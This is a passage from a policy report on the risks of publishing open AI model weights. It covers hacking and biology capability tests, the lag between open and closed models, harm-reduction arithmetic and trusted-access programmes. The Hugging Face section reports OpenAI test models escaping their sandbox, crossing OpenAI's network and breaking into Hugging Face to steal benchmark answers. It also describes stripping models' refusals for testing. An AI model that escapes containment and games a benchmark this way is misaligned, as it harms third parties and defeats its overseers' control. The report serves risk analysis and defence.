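The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version did worse than o3 on every test and could not complete any simulated network attack without hints.

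OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. This made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full data. The remaining half was presumably enough for gpt-oss to learn most of the subject.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions on which the decision to publish depended. The first was whether an attacker could alter the model enough to reach the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach it. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored as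 well or nearly as well.

Seger and colleagues recommended this kind of test in 2023, but its results are uncertain. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss would add. But they also used fairly simple tools and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a real attacker might get more from the model than they did.

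They also warn against judging each release only by how much risk it adds. If every new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could reach the High level without any one of them seeming to add much risk. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because it concluded that the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, and refusal training played no part in that conclusion.

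Few developers state so clearly which attacker they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing begins. Otherwise, two laboratories could both report that a model is safe when one has assumed the attacker is a teenager and the other a state weapons programme.

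SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a very different result from OpenAI's when it tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of SaferAI's offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

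The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave a slightly more favorable assessment. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, which implies that they blocked some. It also found signs that the model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) better than other Chinese open models.

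OpenAI had to remove gpt-oss's refusals to test what the model could do without them, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so outsiders can't tell whether the company ever ran a test like OpenAI's. Zhipu has since written a general framework with Concordia AI, in which Tse and colleagues say that pre-release tests should trigger action at lower levels of ability for open models than for closed ones.

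### What would count as success

The case for a ban assumes that anyone who downloads a capable model can use its dangerous abilities. To refute this, a developer would have to show that a skilled attacker with the weights, a realistic budget and an internet connection could get no more dangerous help from the model than from tools already available. If that were shown, it would hardly matter that nobody could monitor or recall the copies.

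The safeguard would also have to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the developer can't repair other people's copies. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A regulator would therefore have to settle for evidence that independent testers made a serious, well-funded attempt to defeat the safeguard and failed.

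The evidence available in 2026 falls far short of that standard. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models and 560 times as many as the largest GRAM model. Biology is a more promising case than hacking, but the main biology results come from tests of quiz answers and text prediction, and the *Deep Ignorance* defences failed against a combined attack. Nobody has shown how to make a model useless for hacking while keeping it excellent at programming.

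A partial safeguard could still be worth having. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, argues that existing methods could meaningfully reduce the risks. If filtering meant that only a team with a virologist and $200,000 could misuse a model, far fewer people could do it. How much that would weaken the case for a ban depends on how many such teams exist and whether they need the model at all.

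## How much danger an open release adds

Publishing a model's weights gives little help to an attacker who could do the same damage without them. Defenders of open release therefore ask about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Zhang traces the term to a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues and notes that many risk analyses now depend on the concept.

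Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to block a particular model, because blocking it can't remove dangers that exist anyway. But the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. A new open model may look alarming compared with a search engine but unremarkable compared with last month's open model. Compared with a hosted model of equal ability, it mainly adds freedom from the host's screening. Zhang, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report*, warns that a shared baseline is often hard to establish and that the results can mislead.

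Using the latest open model as the baseline can hide a large increase in risk that builds up over many releases, a flaw that OpenAI's researchers noticed when they tested gpt-oss. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each model raises a novice's chance of completing some attack by three percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report that its own model adds very little, yet a novice with the tenth model is thirty points more likely to succeed than one before the first release. A fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed on 1 January 2025, would show the whole increase, but it would also attribute to the tenth model the risk that the first nine had already permanently added. A regulator needs the three-point figure to judge whether blocking the next model would help, and the thirty-point figure to judge whether the models together have added too much risk.

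### Britain's study of hacking ability

The best public measurements are about hacking. In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models in this field and expressed the result as a capability lag:

capability lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model with the same ability

AISI began with 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 would suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

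GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable closed models of four months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

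AISI's headline figure of four to seven months combines a shorter lag on small tasks with a longer one on a complete attack. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. AISI trusts the small tasks more because it has many of them, but only a few simulated networks for testing complete attacks. However, a criminal robbing a company has to finish the attack, so the longer lag may matter more. The longer lag is also harder to interpret, because a model may stall when it can't hack the next machine or when it loses track of a long project.

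The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although this helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on small tasks that both solved every time.

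AISI did not tune the open models for best performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. Its test networks had no human defenders or security software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could steal money from a bank. AISI also warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would make the same leap in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

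### Why Kimi K3 looked so far behind

The next open model seemed far from repeating it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model is given a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program up to running any code the attacker likes.

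| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through "The Last Ones" | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. From that success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone gave it access and told it to.

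These figures are less exact than they look. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Scores also vary between runs, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21 per cent on the same benchmark about two weeks earlier. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would have got less hacking help from them than the table suggests.

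None of that comes close to explaining the difference between 32 and 76 per cent. A difference that large is compatible with a lag of four to seven months because closed models improved very quickly in the spring and summer of 2026. The lag is the time since closed models were where the open model is now, and the difference in scores is how much they have improved since then. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) makes the same distinction for general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a broad index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months before, while the best closed model of the day scored 60.

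Scores on ExploitBench moved in the same way. In early July CAISI reported about 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, both models from April. By late July the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. Kimi K3 had not yet caught up with GPT-5.5, so it was more than three months behind on this test. A six-month lag would also be consistent with AISI's earlier estimate. The Decoder also judged that the result fitted the existing pattern.

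Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives another indication of the lag. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and K3 was the first open model to do so in Irregular's tests. It produced no verified solution on a harder set, which requires finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the best closed models are ahead mostly because they are more reliable over long operations, and less because of basic hacking knowledge. If so, more training on long tasks could close much of the gap, even without teaching the model anything new about security.

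### Autumn 2026

Moonshot soon provided a test of that idea with K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are far too few to show that either model is better. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had. The networks again had no human defenders.

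K3.1 Pro's weights were public by 5 November, which put it roughly four to five months behind Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held". In July, AISI could not tell whether open models would repeat the April leap, but now one has. This result is much more worrying than K3's, even though the lag has hardly changed, because anyone can now download a much more capable model.

Others have estimated the lag in different ways. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index maintained by the research group Epoch AI, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in October. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro with closed models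 in five fields.

| Open model | Ability | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General, on tests CAISI chose | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
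| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | 4–5 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days | Raschka |

V4-Pro was two months behind on the tests its developer chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI's figure is more believable because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so no developer could have trained a model on those answers. Developers usually publish results on well-known tests, where their models may do better than they would on unfamiliar work.

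Methods vary so much that a change of a month or two is weak evidence. The drop in AISI's estimate from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is stronger evidence, because AISI made both measurements itself. All the independent estimates for 2026 lie between about three and eight months, which is a short time for a government to write a law.

### Help with biological weapons

Nothing comparable exists for biology. The most direct measurement would be an uplift trial, in which researchers give some novices an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets with a task. The difference between the groups is the model's marginal contribution. Most public evidence about open models comes from cheaper tests of whether a model answers questions correctly or refuses them.

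Open models have been close behind closed ones in knowledge for some time. In August 2025, OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss came close to the biology performance of o3, a closed model less than four months older. Zhang adds that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of the researchers' estimate for human experts on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

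The results for GLM-5.2 are similar. CAISI gave it 75 per cent on a set of difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, against 79 to 83 per cent for the closed models. On a demanding programming test, it scored 42 per cent, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored about 80. Open models seem to trail less in scientific knowledge than in long practical work, so their lag in biology could be shorter than their lag in hacking. However, the science tests cover far more than biology, and none of the problems were about making weapons.

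GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so a detailed answer with an error that would ruin the experiment could score as well as a correct one. SaferAI's tests put GLM-5.2 a few months behind closed models on biology, but they also tested the model alone, not people using it.

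None of these tests put a novice in a laboratory. They show that open models can and will answer many biology questions, but they don't measure how many more people could make a pathogen because the weights are public. A novice may fail because cells die or equipment breaks, and a model that excels at exam questions may not help much with either.

Developers are also unsure how dangerous their closed models are. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If open models catch up with closed ones as quickly in biology as they do in hacking, the public can already download models for which this risk can't be confidently ruled out. A state programme has its own scientists, so this doesn't show that a lone novice could succeed. Published measurements of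 open models can't show whether the marginal risk in biology is close to nothing or very large.

### What criminals have actually done

So far, most documented criminal activity involving AI has used closed models that frontier companies serve themselves, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published in September 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI. In July, for example, OpenAI reported disrupting a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment scams, romance scams and impersonating the police.

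This is some evidence that open models had added little danger by then. Criminals could use open models but apparently often preferred closed ones, presumably because those were better and easier to use. It also counts against any claim that open release has already led to mass casualties, since we would know about the deaths even if investigators never learned which model the attacker used.

It is weak evidence about smaller crimes, because nobody keeps comparable records of what people do with their own copies. Third-party hosts could screen for misuse more than they seem to. RUSI reviewed what five prominent hosts publish about their services and found that none documented a compulsory classifier on every request and answer. Much of the misuse on these services may therefore go unnoticed.

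The record is also a poor guide to the next year. RUSI was writing two months before the weights of K3.1 Pro came out. At that time, the best open model in the institutes' published tests could complete a simulated attack once in ten attempts, on a network with almost no defences. Criminals who had little use for that model may find its successor more useful. They will have more reason to switch to open models if closed developers screen hacking requests more strictly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the spread of open-source and commercial models to let a wider range of people carry out attacks.

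### The lag as preparation time

AISI treats the lag as a warning period. When a closed model shows a new hacking ability, defenders can expect a downloadable model with the same ability within months. They can use that time, and the closed model, to find and fix the flaws that attackers will soon be able to exploit. According to Martin, the National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models are likely to match today's best closed models in 2027.

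The middle of AISI's estimated range for the lag between closed and open models has fallen from eight months to five and a half, so defenders have lost about two and a half months. Many have less than five and a half months to prepare, because the lag starts when a closed model comes out, even if only the developer's chosen partners can use it. A hospital that isn't one of those partners can't check its own systems with the model and may learn only that an ability exists.

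Testing each open model gives defenders little extra warning. The institutes published their assessment of K3 four days before the weights came out, and AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on 8 December, about a month after the model became available to download. Unless developers are required to wait for such tests, defenders have to prepare for the next open model based on what closed models can do now.

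The lag helps more against hacking than against a pathogen, because a few months may be enough to fix a program but are unlikely to be enough to develop and manufacture a vaccine.

### How much harm a delay prevents

A ban on release would lengthen the warning period. How much harm that prevents depends on how long the delay lasts, how quickly defenders work and how many attackers have other means. The numbers in this example are invented.

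Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability appears in month 0. If everyone could download a model with that ability straight away, criminals would do $120 million of damage with it in the first month. As companies repair their software, the damage the ability can do falls by $10 million a month, reaching zero in month 12. An open model catches up in month 5. Without a ban, the damage from then on is

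70 + 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = $280 million.

A ban delays the open release by six months, to month 11. By then only the last $10 million of damage is possible, so the ban appears to prevent $270 million. But some attackers would have managed anyway, perhaps with a stolen account on a hosted model. If they are responsible for 40 per cent of the damage, the calculation becomes

harm prevented = damage during the delay × share from attackers with no other means = $270 million × 0.6 = $162 million.

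With other assumptions the ban prevents much more or much less:

| Length of delay | Nobody has other means | 40% of damage comes from attackers with other means | 90% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $70 million | $42 million | $7 million |
| 3 months | $180 million | $108 million | $18 million |
| 6 months | $270 million | $162 million | $27 million |

The first month of delay prevents $70 million of damage, but the sixth prevents only $20 million because defenders have made many repairs by then. A government would have to weigh these sums against the benefits that honest users lose during the delay.

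If defenders repaired nothing, the possible damage would stay at $120 million a month. The same six-month ban would then prevent $432 million, again excluding damage by attackers who have other means. But in month 11 the damage would begin at the full rate, the same as without a ban. The same could happen in biology if governments delayed dangerous models without building any defences in the meantime.

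Whether an attacker has other means depends on who they are. A foreign intelligence service can probably build or steal what it needs, so a ban would hardly affect it. A teenager who can't get past a hosted model's screening may have no alternative to an open model.

How long a ban delays public access to a given level of ability depends on who else is publishing models. According to Raschka, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier in general ability in early December, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. An American law that blocked Ergo would not have delayed public access to that level of ability, because Moonshot had published a more capable model the month before.

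## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

A ban that keeps a capable model from criminals also keeps it from people who could use it to defend themselves. The July letter's signers and Amodei disagree about which group gains more from wide access. The answer may differ by type of attack, and it depends on how fast each side can find a weakness, how fast a repair can reach everyone who needs it, who has the money and skill to use AI first, and how much damage one successful attack does.

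### When both sides get faster

Take a flaw in a program that many companies use. The customers are in danger from the day a criminal finds the flaw until the day the last of them has the repair:

days exposed = day the maker finds the flaw + days to repair it everywhere − day the criminal finds it

A negative result means the repair came first and nobody was exposed. In this invented example, the program's maker needs 30 days to get a repair to every customer, and anyone with AI can find flaws ten times faster.

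| Who has the AI | Maker finds the flaw | Every customer has the repair | Criminal finds the flaw | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 60 | 0 |
| Only the criminal | Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 6 | 44 |
| Both | Day 2 | Day 32 | Day 6 | 26 |
| Only the maker | Day 2 | Day 32 | Day 60 | 0 |

Giving AI to both sides speeds them up equally, but customers who were safe before are now in danger for 26 days, because the repair still takes a month. If criminals will have good models whatever the law says, the letter's signers are right that the maker should have them too, because that leaves customers in danger for 26 days instead of 44. If a restriction can keep such models from criminals for a while, the maker should use them before criminals get them.

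If AI also cut the repair time to three days, every customer would be safe by day 5, one day before the criminal found the flaw. So for hacking, a lot depends on whether repairs can keep up with discoveries.

### Repairs in 2026

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised them and more than 40 other organisations up to $100 million of free use of its model Mythos Preview. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

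By May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations that own their code could often repair it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI reported that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its security tool as fixed.

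Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, have been much slower. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details.

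The harshest assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. It compares 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed on 2 November. The comparison is unfair because most of those findings were candidates that no person had checked. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). A later EconoTimes article, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), gives a higher count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, which is still only about one in eight.

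More vulnerability reports can also mean more work for volunteer maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a free scanning service, which the company offers because its own reviewers can't keep up. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports about it and confirmed six as minor.

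Flaws are staying secret for less time. Anthropic used to give maintainers 90 days before it published a flaw. From January 2027 it will give them 30 days for serious flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) attributes the change to the growing likelihood that different models will find the same bug. According to VulnCheck, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. If other researchers are finding the same flaws, criminals can too. Anthropic accepts that some repairs, such as those to critical infrastructure, will take longer than 30 days.

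So far, criminals seem to have used very few of the flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck found attacks on two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws by the middle of the year, which is roughly the usual rate. Giving defenders a head start may have worked, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, in which case slow repairs matter less than they seem to.

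These figures come mostly from a period when the best models at hacking were closed. GLM-5.3 is a better test of wide access because its weights are public. In one comparison it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), citing Nathan Lambert, reports in *GLM-5.3* that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. This is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time and criminals rarely say which model they used. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 significantly strengthens attackers, but accept that defenders can benefit from it too.

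Anthropic expects a dangerous interim period followed by much safer software. That is plausible, because each repaired flaw leaves one fewer for criminals to find, and developers can check new programs before releasing them. A ban or delay would be most useful during that interim period.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of an open model helping a defender began with an attack by closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure their full capabilities, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its classifiers.

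According to OpenAI (2026), the test machines could install software only through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, worked their way through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them. They did this without access to Hugging Face's source code, which weakens one of defenders' traditional advantages.

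Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, gives the company's account of the attack, written before it knew who was responsible. The attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and run code on one of Hugging Face's machines. It then collected credentials and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

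Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring noticed the intrusion. Staff had to work out what a swarm of automated agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

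The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own machines. With its help they rebuilt the timeline, identified which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours rather than the usual days. None of the attack data or credentials left the company.

The incident shows that a hosted model's safeguards can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open model can do the work instead. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

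This investigation is weaker evidence against a ban on the most dangerous open models. GLM-5.2 could interpret the log even though it was far behind the frontier at building attacks. A ban on models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have left GLM-5.2 available, though a stricter ban might not have. One successful investigation also can't show whether open models help defenders more than criminals overall.

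Trusted access, in which a developer relaxes its safeguards for approved defenders, might have met part of the same need. OpenAI had such a programme but added Hugging Face only after the attack. Earlier approval would probably have prevented the refusals but not the privacy problem, because Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company, possibly the one whose models had stolen them.

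### Who gets trusted access

Both companies have since widened their programmes. OpenAI split Daybreak into two levels in August (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026), and Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme in October.

| Level of access | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators of any size, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of finding flaws |
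| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations only |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Verified organisations, with US government involvement in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Most defensive work | Approved individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced flaw research and authorised test attacks | Approved individuals and organisations |

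The levels of access differ a lot in what they allow. On simulated attacks, Anthropic's ordinary service blocked the model at the first prompt every time. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts, while Red Team Access blocked none and the model completed 34. When OpenAI tested requests for advanced attack techniques, its special cybersecurity model, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent of them, against 2 per cent for the general model under Daybreak Blue. A defender with basic approval can therefore investigate an attack but may not get help building one to check whether a flaw is dangerous.

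Small organisations have had to wait longest. Glasswing began with about 50 partners and added about 150 in June, mostly organisations where Anthropic thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the best tools. Anthropic opened the merged programme to regional hospitals and town utilities on 6 October, by which time criminals had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month.

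A hospital without security experts couldn't do much with either kind of model. It mostly needs its suppliers to fix their software and someone to install the updates. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partial answer, in which approved security firms use the models on behalf of customers, who never get direct access. OpenAI admits that too many defenders still have no access.

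Foreign defenders have further reasons to worry about relying on closed models, none of which apply to open weights. OpenAI's government partnerships cover Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the EU's institutions, and it also works with Britain, according to SecurityBrief UK. That list includes no governments in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Even approved users depend on the American government, which in June ordered a suspension of all access to two Claude models. As of early October, Anthropic also required every enrolled organisation to let it keep their data to monitor for misuse, though it planned an alternative.

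Trusted access could probably meet most defenders' needs if companies approved them quickly and before an emergency. But the more members a programme has, the more likely that some are criminals or have had their passwords stolen by one. OpenAI now requires individual members to use physical security keys. A programme with hundreds of thousands of members would give criminals some dangerous help, although the developer could still close accounts.

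### Why biology may be different

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worries that capable models could quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons "with widely available materials". He expects defence to take years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that rushed out COVID-19 vaccines.

COVID-19 mostly supports the part of his argument about defence. Scientists designed one of the main vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise the first vaccines for general use until that December, after large trials. Many countries waited much longer for enough doses. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little time. His "years" is too pessimistic for the first injection but fair for protecting most of the world. A contagious virus can also spread far beyond its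 first victims, whereas a company that loses its data can often restore it from a backup.

Publishing a model's weights would help defenders less in biology than in hacking. Everyone who runs a server has to defend it, but relatively few organisations develop vaccines, and they are fairly easy to identify. A developer could give them access to a hosted model that keeps its dangerous biological knowledge, and withhold that model from everyone else. This would leave out some good researchers, especially in poorer countries, but the loss would be much smaller than if every hospital and utility went without help against hackers.

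Amodei's claim that an attack could be quick is much less certain. An attacker who knows how to make a pathogen still has to grow it, keep it alive and spread it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and in the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as investigators know, those attempts killed nobody. However, some of them failed because of mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser, or a good model, might have caught.

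Controls on DNA synthesis are another defense. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. These checks work regardless of which model the customer used, so they also help against stolen or foreign models, which a national release ban can't reach. They work poorly if customers can go to a supplier that doesn't check, and they don't stop anyone from obtaining a pathogen from nature or an existing collection.

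Governments can also prepare defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as better ventilation, stocks of good masks and sewage monitoring for new diseases. These would slow an outbreak while scientists worked on a vaccine, though they too take years to put in place.

These are good reasons to doubt that an attack would be quick or easy, and to spend money on measures other than restricting models. But they aren't reasons to expect that publishing a model able to help with such an attack would benefit defenders more than attackers.

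### The comparison with open-source software

The July letter asks the United States to treat open weights as it treated open-source code. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) examines a stronger version of the comparison, made by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He argued that open models are safer than closed ones because, as programmers say of open-source code, somebody will find each flaw if enough people look.

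Open weights help defenders find flaws, because outsiders can test a model freely and publish what they learn. Fixing those flaws is much harder. A programmer who finds a flaw in the operating system Linux can read the faulty code and propose a correction, which the maintainers can adopt for everybody. Someone who finds bad behaviour in a model can inspect only the weights. Without the training data, outsiders can usually do little more than guess why the behaviour arose, and they can't confidently predict what a change would do.

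The comparison with open-source software also has a more basic problem. People who run Linux have a reason to install security updates because its flaws endanger them. But a criminal who wants a model that can hack other people has no reason to replace it with a safer version, even if thousands of honest people have examined the weights.

Published hacking tools are a closer comparison. Security testers and criminals have shared such tools for decades. A tool that exploits one known flaw stops working on any machine whose owner has installed the fix. A published model remains useful for longer because it can look for new flaws. But its abilities stay the same, so it will find fewer flaws if developers use better models to check their programs before release. That helps people who install updates, but a hospital with a ten-year-old scanner that nobody can update would still be in danger.

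Biological attacks target people, who don't become harder to infect just because newer models exist. The danger from an old model would shrink only if governments had built defences in the meantime.

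## Rules that apply before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous model away from the public has to act before the developer publishes it. It can ban the release or apply a less strict rule.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides on release | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Training a large model | The developer | How it assessed the risks |
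| Mandatory testing | Training a large or capable model | The developer, unless a regulator can act on the results | Test results, sometimes from outsiders |
| Staged or delayed release | Worrying results, or a fixed waiting period | The developer or a regulator, at each stage | That the last stage revealed no serious problem |
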